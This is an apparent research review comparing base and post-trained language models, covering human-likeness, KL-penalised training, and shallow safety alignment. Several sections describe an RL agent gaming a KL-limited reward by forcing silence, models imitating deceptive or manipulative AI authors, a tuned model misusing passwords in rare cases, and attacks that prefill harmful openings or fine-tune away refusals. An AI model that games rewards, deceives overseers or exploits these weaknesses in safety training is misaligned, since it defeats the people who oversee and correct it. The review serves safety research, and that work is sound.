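Base models also tend to predict people's behavior better than post-trained models do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. Some players bargained over how to divide money or haggled over a price. Others decided whether to believe a seller's claims, or played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a similar game. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". In each pair, they counted the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices as the better predictor.

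Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, their median advantage in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in price negotiation, but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games. The prompt format doesn't explain the advantage, because base models still won about five times as often as they lost whether both models received plain text or the assistant's chat format. Shapira and colleagues excluded about half of the possible comparisons because one of the models put too little probability on valid choices or neither predicted people well. Base models still won most comparisons under every other cut-off the team tried.

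The post-trained models won most comparisons where there was no history to take into account, including 57 of 71 on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 to 32 in round one but lost 82 to 4 from round two onwards.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards how people ought to behave. In one-shot games, people's choices correlate fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and a model trained on approved behaviour may underestimate how often they do. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since it would probably have hurt the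 post-trained models in one-shot games too.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers much more than games, using about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Overconfidence explains only part of the difference, since the post-trained models' most likely answers also matched people's answers less well.

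None of these studies varies the amount of SFT. West and Potts, Shapira and colleagues, and Binz and colleagues all compare models as their developers released them, usually after preference training or reinforcement learning as well. It is therefore unclear whether a model tuned on a thousand examples would keep nearly all of the base model's advantage or lose much of it.

There is a mathematical reason to expect preference training to have this effect. Suppose a developer rewards a model for preferred answers and penalises its reverse KL from a reference model. The best possible result is then

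π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Say 60% of people would answer a question briefly and 40% at length, and raters prefer long answers by enough to triple their odds. A model that began as a perfect copy of human behaviour would then answer at length 67% of the time. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show that such a copy stays accurate only if people like all the answers equally.

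They also tested this by training Qwen and Llama assistants on answers that people had written on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Compared with equal weighting, giving more weight to popular answers lowered the probability the models assigned to unseen human answers. Giving more weight to unpopular answers also lowered it, and assigning the same weights at random lowered it at least as much.

Further fine-tuning directly on human answers restored human-likeness best. Binz and colleagues found something similar with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The fine-tuning improved its predictions of people by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen in training, more than the average loss from post-training. So closeness to the base model is a useful rough proxy here for closeness to people, but training on the right data can bring a model closer to people than its base was.

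The usefulness argument also doesn't require a single model to do everything. A researcher who wants to simulate a negotiation can use the base model, if its developer has released it, while everyone else uses a heavily tuned assistant. The argument is stronger when one conversation requires both simulating people and assisting the user, as when an assistant advises someone on how the other side will respond to an offer.

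### The argument from predictability

The safety argument goes like this:

1. A model trained only to predict text produces what people would be likely to write in the situation the prompt describes.
2. People know a lot about what other people write, so they can roughly anticipate what the model will do.
3. Fine-tuning that only makes some kinds of human text more likely leaves the output familiar, so people can still anticipate it.
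4. The further training pushes a model towards outputs that people would not have written, the less anyone can infer about it from human text.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop this idea at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process by which events in the world lead to web pages and those pages end up in the training data. A prompt works as evidence, so given the opening of a physics textbook, the model predicts the rest of a document that starts that way. They propose getting useful work from such a model by describing situations in which capable people would have written something useful.

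Hubinger and colleagues also think that training on prediction is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, meaning a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Prediction is a simple objective that doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and a model needs little knowledge of its own situation to do well at it. They say this is far from a guarantee. To predict people who make long-term plans, a model needs some internal machinery for planning, and reinforcement learning could lead the model to use that machinery to choose its own outputs.

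They consider SFT "basically fine" as long as the data resemble pretraining data, because such training just continues pretraining. They worry about examples that the model wrote itself and about examples selected for high reward. On this view, the source of the examples matters much more than their number. A developer could train on a million ordinary documents without weakening the argument, while a few thousand answers chosen by a reward model might weaken it a lot. Many instruction datasets now contain text written by other models, which also fits poorly with the idea of predicting people. So the argument supports light fine-tuning only when the examples are unlike human text, and even then it doesn't establish how light the training must be.

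The formula for KL-penalised training helps make the third step more precise. If the reward only rules out some outputs, the formula gives those outputs zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Suppose 50% of the recipes in the training data are vegetarian, rising to 70% among those that take less than half an hour. If a developer trains the model to write only these quick recipes, about 70% of its recipes should be vegetarian. Someone who knows recipes well could predict this without reading the model's output or being able to write as well as the model.

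The forecast fails when the reward depends on something the text only partly determines. Suppose a charity trains a model to write fundraising letters and rewards a letter only if the recipient donates. Most good letters fail, because the recipient is short of money or never opens the envelope. If training continues on this reward, it will favour the few texts that get money from almost anyone, such as a convincing threat or a fake tax bill. Knowing what successful charity letters usually look like would not have helped anyone predict this. The KL penalty keeps such letters rare for a while, because they were improbable under the pretrained model, but a large enough reward outweighs it.

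The strength of the penalty therefore matters a great deal, and developers usually choose it for performance. This may not be a problem if a weak penalty spoils a model's output long before the model becomes dangerous, because developers would then have their own reasons to keep models close to the starting point. A little evidence supports this. Tomasz Korbak and others trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write code that compiles. Without a penalty, much more of the code compiled, but the programs became shorter and simpler. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training moves a model away from its reference, quality by the standard the developer cares about rises and then falls. But these models were too weak to do anything dangerous. A more capable one might find a strategy that earns a high reward, pleases its developer and is still unsafe.

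### Bad authors and predicted AIs

A model can be predictable without being safe. People write scams, insults and instructions for making weapons, and a good predictor of human text will produce all of these when the context suggests them. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers far more often than the chat version, so moving away from the pretrained distribution made that model safer, at least by this measure. The claim that every step away from that distribution weakens a guarantee assumes that the base model had a useful guarantee to begin with.

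Hubinger and colleagues worry more about models imitating dangerous AI authors than dangerous human ones. They had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, and when they prompted it to name the author, it answered "an AI writer". That model had already been tuned to act as an assistant, which may explain the answer. But the problem doesn't depend on this example, because the better the work someone asks for, the more likely a good predictor is to attribute it to an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have suggested a grandmaster in 1990, but today it suggests a computer. If the user asks for something far beyond current human ability, such as a complete solution to AI safety, the most likely author might be a powerful system trying to manipulate its readers. A model could attempt to imitate such a system without being nearly as capable itself.

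This makes the approach safest when dangerous AI systems are unlikely anyway, because a predictor will then rarely imitate one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want models to predict people working without AI, and they call it highly unsafe to ask a predictor what an AI would say. But developers do something close to this when they train a base model to answer as an AI assistant. With light fine-tuning, more of the assistant's character has to come from pretraining text about AIs.

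Training examples that all show good behaviour may still not determine what the model will imitate. Hubinger and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for helpfulness could produce a model that predicts a helpful AI, or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful. The same is presumably true of SFT on a thousand polite answers, since either an honest author or a scheming one could have written all of them. Pretraining would largely determine which author the model imitates in a new situation.

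The safety argument can also conflict with the argument from usefulness. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to something people do write, but only indirectly for giving some probability to things no one would write. A base model's variety therefore includes outputs that no person would have produced. Reinforcement learning tends to remove these, along with much of the variety found in human writing. West and Potts count this narrowing as a loss, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest it could be good for safety.

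### A small average can hide a large change

A fine-tuned model can become dangerous in rare situations while its KL divergence from the base model, averaged over many prompts, stays tiny. So even if we accept that the base model is safe enough, a low average doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is too.

Take a model that handles a million requests a day. In one request out of 100,000, it comes across a password that it could misuse. The base model misuses it once in 1,000 such cases, and the tuned model does so 99% of the time. On those requests, the KL from tuned to base is

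0.99 ln(0.99/0.001) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.999) ≈ 6.8 nats

If the two models behave identically on all other requests, the average KL divergence is about 0.00007 nats. A harmless change in tone that added half a nat to every response would raise the average by more than 7,000 times that amount. Yet the tuned model misuses a password about ten times a day, while the base model would do so about once every hundred days. Measuring KL in the other direction doesn't help, because that average is also below 0.0001 nats. A developer who tested 1,000 random requests would have a 99% chance of seeing no affected requests.

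Checking the largest divergence on any prompt would be better than checking the average, but it requires finding the prompts where the divergence is largest. The cause of the change also matters. Random drift is unlikely to produce the most harmful behaviour, but training that rewards that behaviour will keep making it more likely for as long as the KL penalty allows.

### What an optimiser can do within a KL limit

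Limiting a model's KL divergence from a trusted person would give quite strong protection, because the divergence is infinite if the model has any chance of doing something the person would never do. But developers can't compute the KL divergence from a person, so they use a model that imitates people instead. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this substitution can remove most of the protection.

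Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't add up as ordinary distances do. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a colleague's files, but an imitation of that person does so 0.5% of the time. The KL from person to imitation is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard of training. If a tuned model also deletes the files 0.5% of the time, its KL from the imitation is zero, but its KL from the person is infinite because the person never deletes them.

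The main proof concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen. Each explanation is a program, and an explanation L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler ones count for more. Take any program that has predicted the person's actions well. A slightly longer program makes exactly the same predictions until some event E that has never happened before, and then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. No evidence so far can count against this second program, because the two have never disagreed. Its only disadvantage is its extra length:

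Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the reward, E is the new event, and d is a small constant. The remaining term is v, the level of reward the agent aims for, multiplied by ξ, the probability the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. The imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to reward-seeking behaviour after E, even if the person would never behave that way.

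A reinforcement-learning agent can exploit the probability that the imitator assigns to reward-seeking behaviour. Making certain something that had probability q adds ln(1/q) nats of KL divergence, so if that probability is at least 2^-Δ, switching to the behaviour adds at most about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 100 bits, that would be 69 nats. This increase occurs only once, however long the agent goes on seeking reward, because the imitator soon assigns high probability to more of the same behaviour. A capable agent under a KL limit could wait for something simple and new to happen, and then do almost anything that earns reward.

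More training data helps very little. Some simple events that had never happened before will occur in the added data, so E takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same weakness in a real model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, while the ordinary base model wrote the student's replies. The reward measured how positive each reply sounded. A hard limit capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at either 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation.

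With 20 nats of KL from the base model, the teaching agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many more replies. Most of the agent's KL came at the start of the conversation, when it established the silence. Staying silent after that added almost no KL, because the base model also predicted that a silent exchange would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, judged the untuned model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

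Ten nats of KL divergence is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model would do in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably much further from human teachers than from the base model. When they made the conversations longer without raising the limit, the 20-nat agent sent empty messages more often, although its average KL per token was lower. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL for a whole episode rather than the average per token.

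This experiment only partly supports the theorem. The agent found a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, and it did so with little KL divergence. But the proof relies on a behaviour being simple because it earns the most reward, and the silence was simple for other reasons. The proof also assumes a perfect reasoner, which no one can build. Cohen and colleagues argue that a problem that affects even such a careful learner should worry people who build ever more careful ones. That seems reasonable as a warning, though it doesn't establish how tight a KL limit on an actual model should be.

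They propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. If the chance of deleting the files is 2%, 0.1% and zero under three explanations, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rarer over time. As long as the set includes the true explanation, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the person. However, no one knows how to build such an imitator with a practical amount of computation, and keeping a model this close to human behaviour could also prevent it from doing much better than people.

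Most of this does not apply directly to SFT. The theorem is about an agent that searches for reward, while SFT raises the probability of responses that someone has already chosen. Light SFT on ordinary answers does not train the model to search for strange behaviour that the base model happens to allow. The danger returns if the responses were selected for high reward, because Hubinger and colleagues regard training on such responses as essentially the same as reinforcement learning.

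But the point about imitation applies even to a model with no fine-tuning, because a base model gives some probability to things that no trusted person would do. Staying close to the base model preserves that probability. Most developers also follow SFT with reinforcement learning, and often use KL divergence to measure how far it moves the model from the SFT model. If the SFT model is a lightly tuned predictor of human text, the optimiser can exploit the same weakness, so keeping SFT light offers little protection during reinforcement learning.

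## The view that light fine-tuning leaves behaviour weakly anchored

Critics of light fine-tuning worry that if post-training mainly selects a style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, the base model's other tendencies remain. A base model has learned to write threats, scams and flattery. Training it on a thousand polite examples may make such text less likely without removing the tendency to write it, so an unusual prompt or later training could bring it back. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow", cites theoretical work in which tuned models revert towards the pretrained distribution, and argues for building in safety during pretraining.

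The main evidence is Qi and colleagues' study of refusals. It shows fairly clearly that safety training can be shallow in one particular sense, but it is much weaker evidence that the training was too light.

### The opening words of a refusal

Qi and colleagues distinguish shallow safety alignment, which mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, from deep alignment, which lets a model return to refusing after a bad start. To see which the tuned models had, they took 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from another model, and compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each position in the answer.

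As described earlier, the tuned and base models' predictions differed much less after the first few tokens, so once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model continues it much as the base model would. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. Safety training had therefore changed the later predictions too, but by less.

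The tuned models almost always refused in the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues also started the Gemma base model's answers with openings like these, and the result was much the same as for Llama's base model. Gemma's base model gave harmful answers 85.4% of the time without a supplied opening, but only 1.0% to 14.1% of the time after one of five refusal openings. With the best opening, it was slightly safer on this measure than the tuned Gemma, which gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time without one. The likely reason is that in ordinary text, people who say they can't help don't usually go on to help. The base model had learned this pattern in pretraining and only lacked the tendency to open with a refusal.

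Safety that depends so heavily on the first few words can fail whenever an answer happens to start differently.

### Why training settles for the opening

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.95. The model now gives the harmful answer less than 0.1% of the time, so an ordinary safety test would find almost nothing wrong.

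Standard training gives the model little reason to change more than the start of its responses. People who write example refusals for SFT don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing, so the model never sees how to recover from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the grader has little chance to penalise what would come next. Preference data may add to the problem, since *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that what distinguishes the preferred response often lies in its early tokens.

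Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that the model learns little from the later words of a refusal, because the base model already expects them and training depends mostly on unexpected tokens. Their proof assumes that the probabilities of these later words approach 100%, but in the Llama models they tested, they levelled off at around 50%, which leaves a fair amount to learn. Even so, the model is learning to continue a refusal it has already started, which doesn't help when the answer has started badly.

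Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a more general proof for training that minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the whole answer, given its first t tokens. The training signal from position t is the average, over possible beginnings, of

Cov(hₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

This is the covariance between the expected harm and the direction of weight change that makes the chosen token more likely. Suppose an answer has begun with a refusal and will end harmlessly whatever the next token is. Then hₜ is the same for every choice, so the covariance is zero and that position provides no training signal about harm. If the first k tokens always settle whether an answer is harmful, no position after k provides a signal, and the KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour there close to the base model's.

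In real answers, the first words did not fully determine whether the rest was harmful. After some refusal openings, base models still produced harmful answers up to 16% of the time. Young also shows that the signal is weak wherever a token has little influence on the outcome, and this weaker result probably fits real models better.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' first remedy is to supply the missing examples, in which a refusal begins partway through a harmful answer. They wrote 256 training cases, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse straight away, and otherwise it learned to refuse after reading between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The delayed refusals make text that no person would write, in which the answer breaks off in the middle of a step and a refusal follows. To protect the model's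 ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers.

The extra training took about 160 weight updates on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It cut the rate at which the model continued a harmful opening into a harmful answer from 42.1% to 2.8% for openings of 5 tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% for openings of 40 tokens. On two other stress tests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. General quality dropped slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. After later fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid much of the safety gain, raising the rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

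This remedy moves the model further from its base version, at least on harmful text. In Young's analysis, adding a training reward β for starting to recover at a given point raises the log-odds of recovering there by β. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, then with β = 5 the tuned model does so 60% of the time, and the KL divergence at that point is about 2.1 nats. Someone who wants the model to stay close to the pretrained distribution everywhere would have to count this as a drawback. But the divergence can be confined to the prompts where it is useful, as *SAVeR²* found with its reasoning-based training.

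### Protecting the opening

The second remedy accepts that safety depends on the opening words and tries to protect them during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues replace the usual loss on the token at position t with

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ)])

where p₀ is the probability under the original assistant, p is the current probability, both given the text so far, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. When βₜ is small, this behaves like ordinary SFT. When βₜ is large, the push on a token fades as soon as the model has moved noticeably. For example, once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, βₜ = 2 reduces the push to 2% of its ordinary strength, while βₜ = 0.1 leaves 89%. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

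The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on three datasets. Before fine-tuning, the percentage was 1.5%. "Warm-up" means the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary SFT | SFT with warm-up | New loss | New loss with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
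| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

On harmful data the new loss clearly helps, especially when combined with warm-up. On harmless data, warm-up alone provides nearly all the benefit, so a developer with clean data may need only warm-up. Token position also matters. With βₜ = 2 at every token, the model stayed safe but could hardly learn. After training on GSM8K it solved only 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary SFT.

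Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words instead of positions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and looked for tokens that it gave more probability than its base version did. The top 50 include "cannot", "I" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. Raising the scores of these 50 tokens in the base model cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens did not help. During later fine-tuning, their method, PACT, penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the 50 tokens and leaves the rest of the vocabulary mostly free to change.

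They tested it by fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. When the other examples were maths problems, Qwen's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test rose from 7.0% to 94.5% with ordinary SFT, 80.0% with Qi and colleagues' loss and 29.5% with PACT. PACT also let the model learn the maths (80.9% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for ordinary SFT), but with Qi and colleagues' loss the model got no better at it. That loss may have done poorly because training ran for about 7,500 updates, compared with about 50 in Qi and colleagues' own test on harmful examples.

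It is less clear that the improvement comes from using only 50 tokens. In a run on news articles, 73.0% of answers were harmful with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The rate fell most, to 10.5%, when Wang and colleagues based the target probabilities partly on a copy of the original assistant that was given the answer so far but not the prompt. This kept harmful prompts in the training data from weakening the target.

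### Depth and amount of training

None of these experiments compares light fine-tuning with heavy fine-tuning, and how far a change reaches into an answer is a different variable from how much training produced it. The Llama and Gemma assistants had received their developers' full post-training, and Qi and colleagues chose them because their safety training was the closest among open models to that of the leading commercial systems. If alignment is shallow even in these models, a small amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

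The recovery examples support this. Training on 256 of them for 160 updates gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a depth that Meta's entire post-training had not. This training came on top of Meta's, so it doesn't show that 256 examples would be enough for a base model, but the chat model had evidently lacked a certain kind of example.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, varied how deeply training changed the models while keeping the data the same. They took copies of three assistants that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them using DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. One version was trained on the pairs in random order, and the other in three stages, easier pairs first, with each stage using the previous stage's model as its reference. The number of updates was the same for two of the assistants and lower for the third. Between tokens 20 and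 100 of an unsafe answer, random order made a typical token about 27 times less likely than before training, and staging made it about 8,100 times less likely. On unfamiliar harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers was 23.5% with random order and 9.9% with stages. Changing the reference lets a model move further from its starting point, so the two versions could change by different amounts even with equal training.

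Young argues that no amount of extra data or training would deepen alignment under the standard objective. When the penalty on harm is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the KL divergence at every position, so the total change grows but the share at later positions stays about the same. The proof doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy given answers instead of minimising expected harm.

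A defender of the original worry could answer that "too little training" should be judged separately at each position in an answer. Bach and colleagues describe the later parts of an answer as undertrained, because the training signal weakens as the answer goes on. When they continued training on harmful contexts and penalised tokens that the base model preferred, the success rate of attacks fell by between 48% and 98%. On their account, ordinary training might reach the later tokens if it went on long enough, whereas on Young's it would not. A developer could test this by extending an ordinary safety-training run and measuring the KL divergence late in harmful answers. Either way, the successful fixes aim training at the neglected positions rather than adding more of the usual examples.

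Critics could also say that if full commercial post-training is shallow, fine-tuning on a thousand examples will hardly do better. That seems likely when the examples are of the usual kind. Presumably none of LIMA's few examples on harmful requests showed how to recover from a bad start. But this is a reason to choose the examples differently, and a set of a thousand could easily include 256 recovery examples.

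Critics also sometimes mix different meanings of "shallow". *Beyond Safe Data* supports its charge with the concentration on early tokens, the small share of neurons involved in refusals, and hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models and that survived later safety training. The last example shows that safety training can miss things, but also that fine-tuned behaviour can be very hard to remove. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found another kind of concentration. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT left internal representations nearly unchanged through most layers and altered them mainly in the last few. Every token of an answer passes through those last layers, so this finding doesn't show whether the change is limited to the opening words.

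Concentrating safety training near the start of the output may even be a sensible design. *ShallowDefend* (2026) does this deliberately, but has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies, so that the reply depends on the decision rather than on a stock phrase.

Refusals are also unusual because a model can usually settle whether it will refuse in its first few words. Honesty can remain open for longer, since a model can make up a fact in the tenth sentence of an answer that began well. By Young's reasoning, there would then be a useful training signal wherever the outcome is still open. The evidence from refusals is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a lightly tuned model would keep habits such as admitting uncertainty.

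## The view that the amount of fine-tuning is the wrong thing to control

The success of the 256 recovery examples fits a broader view among some researchers that the number of examples, epochs or updates is a poor thing to control. They think what matters is where training pushes the model, since a short run can take it further from its starting point than a long one.

The main evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared SFT with reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*.

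### Equal gains, unequal forgetting

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which meant choosing the right call to an outside program. SFT and reinforcement learning used the same prompts. In SFT, the model copied correct answers written by stronger models (DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry). In reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on six unrelated tests of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding.

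Training settings affect both how much a model learns and how much it forgets, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on the old tests hardly changed. SFT could reach similar accuracy, but only with substantial forgetting. In maths, even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, forgetting increased quickly as the model approached high accuracy. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had better initial scores on the old tests but showed the same trade-off in chemistry.

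Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor they found was the forward KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can measure this without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

Most of the evidence for this "law" comes from a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing, with about 500 runs for each method. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. Two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits for SFT gave different trade-offs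 between learning the digits and forgetting the clothing, but the results fell on the same KL curve. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation. They attribute the weaker fit to noisy measurements, but other causes of forgetting could also contribute.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose the starting model gives probability 0.4 to a right answer A, 0.1 to another right answer B and 0.5 to wrong answers. If training moves it to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the KL from new to old is

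0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

Putting all the probability on B instead gives ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. Both models are always right, so an accuracy test could not distinguish them.

More generally, let S be the set of right answers, p the starting model and q any model that is always right. Then

KL(q‖p) = −ln p(S) + KL(q‖p(· | S))

where p(· | S) is what remains of the starting model after deleting its wrong answers. Every fully correct model has to pay the first term, which is 0.69 nats here. The second term is avoidable, and it is zero only if the right answers keep their old proportions.

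Reinforcement learning tends to keep those proportions because it learns from the model's own samples. Out of 100 samples, about 40 will be A and 10 will be B, so A is reinforced four times as often. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, this kind of training converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that the set of models training can reach has a convenient geometric shape, which neural networks generally lack, so it suggests that language models have this tendency but doesn't guarantee it. SFT has no such tendency. If the training examples always choose B, SFT pushes the model toward always choosing B, which has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the starting model.

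The proof uses KL from new to old, whereas the law uses KL from old to new. With KL from old to new, every model that is exactly 100% correct is infinitely far from the starting model, because the starting model gave wrong answers a probability of 0.5. Real models always leave a little probability on wrong answers, so the divergence is finite. If one model ends at 0.792 for A, 0.198 for B and 0.01 for wrong answers, and another ends at 0.005, 0.985 and 0.01, their KL divergences are 1.61 and 3.48 nats, so the model that kept both answers is still closer to the start.

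Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also trains the model away from wrong answers, which could have been why it forgets less. To check, the team tried two other methods on the chemistry questions. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, and it did about as well as full reinforcement learning. The other trained it on both right and wrong answers that other models had written, and it behaved like SFT. The amount of forgetting evidently depended on whether the model had written the answers itself.

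So SFT should do just as well with the right data. In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which fully correct distribution of labels was closest to the starting network's predictions for each image. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the strongest evidence that the distribution a model is trained toward matters more than the training method. But a developer can't build such an oracle for ordinary conversation, because no one can list every good answer to an open question the way one can list the five labels with the right parity for a digit.

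Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen assistants with up to 8 billion parameters. They also found that reinforcement learning forgot less, and that removing its KL penalty usually made little difference. However, one result fits poorly with the simple explanation. They sampled answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones and used them for two epochs of SFT. Apart from sampling noise, this keeps the correct answers in the same relative proportions as in the starting model, yet the training forgot much more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. Sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each epoch substantially reduced the forgetting.

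A likely reason is that a fixed dataset holds only a few answers to each prompt, and a model can memorise them. In the example above, suppose the dataset has one right answer per prompt, A for 80% of prompts and B for the rest. A model that memorises these answers ends up an average of 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 2.30 ≈ 1.19 nats from the starting model, compared with 0.69 if it learns the proportions. Repeated passes over the same examples make memorisation more likely, so the amount of training can matter even when the model wrote all the data itself.

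### Does distance always predict forgetting?

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the law on a different kind of task. They trained assistants on new documents, either 5,000 invented news reports or 3,226 biomedical texts. For two models, they compared the KL on those documents with the drop in instruction-following and maths scores. A positive correlation means that models that had moved further from their starting point had forgotten more.

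| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

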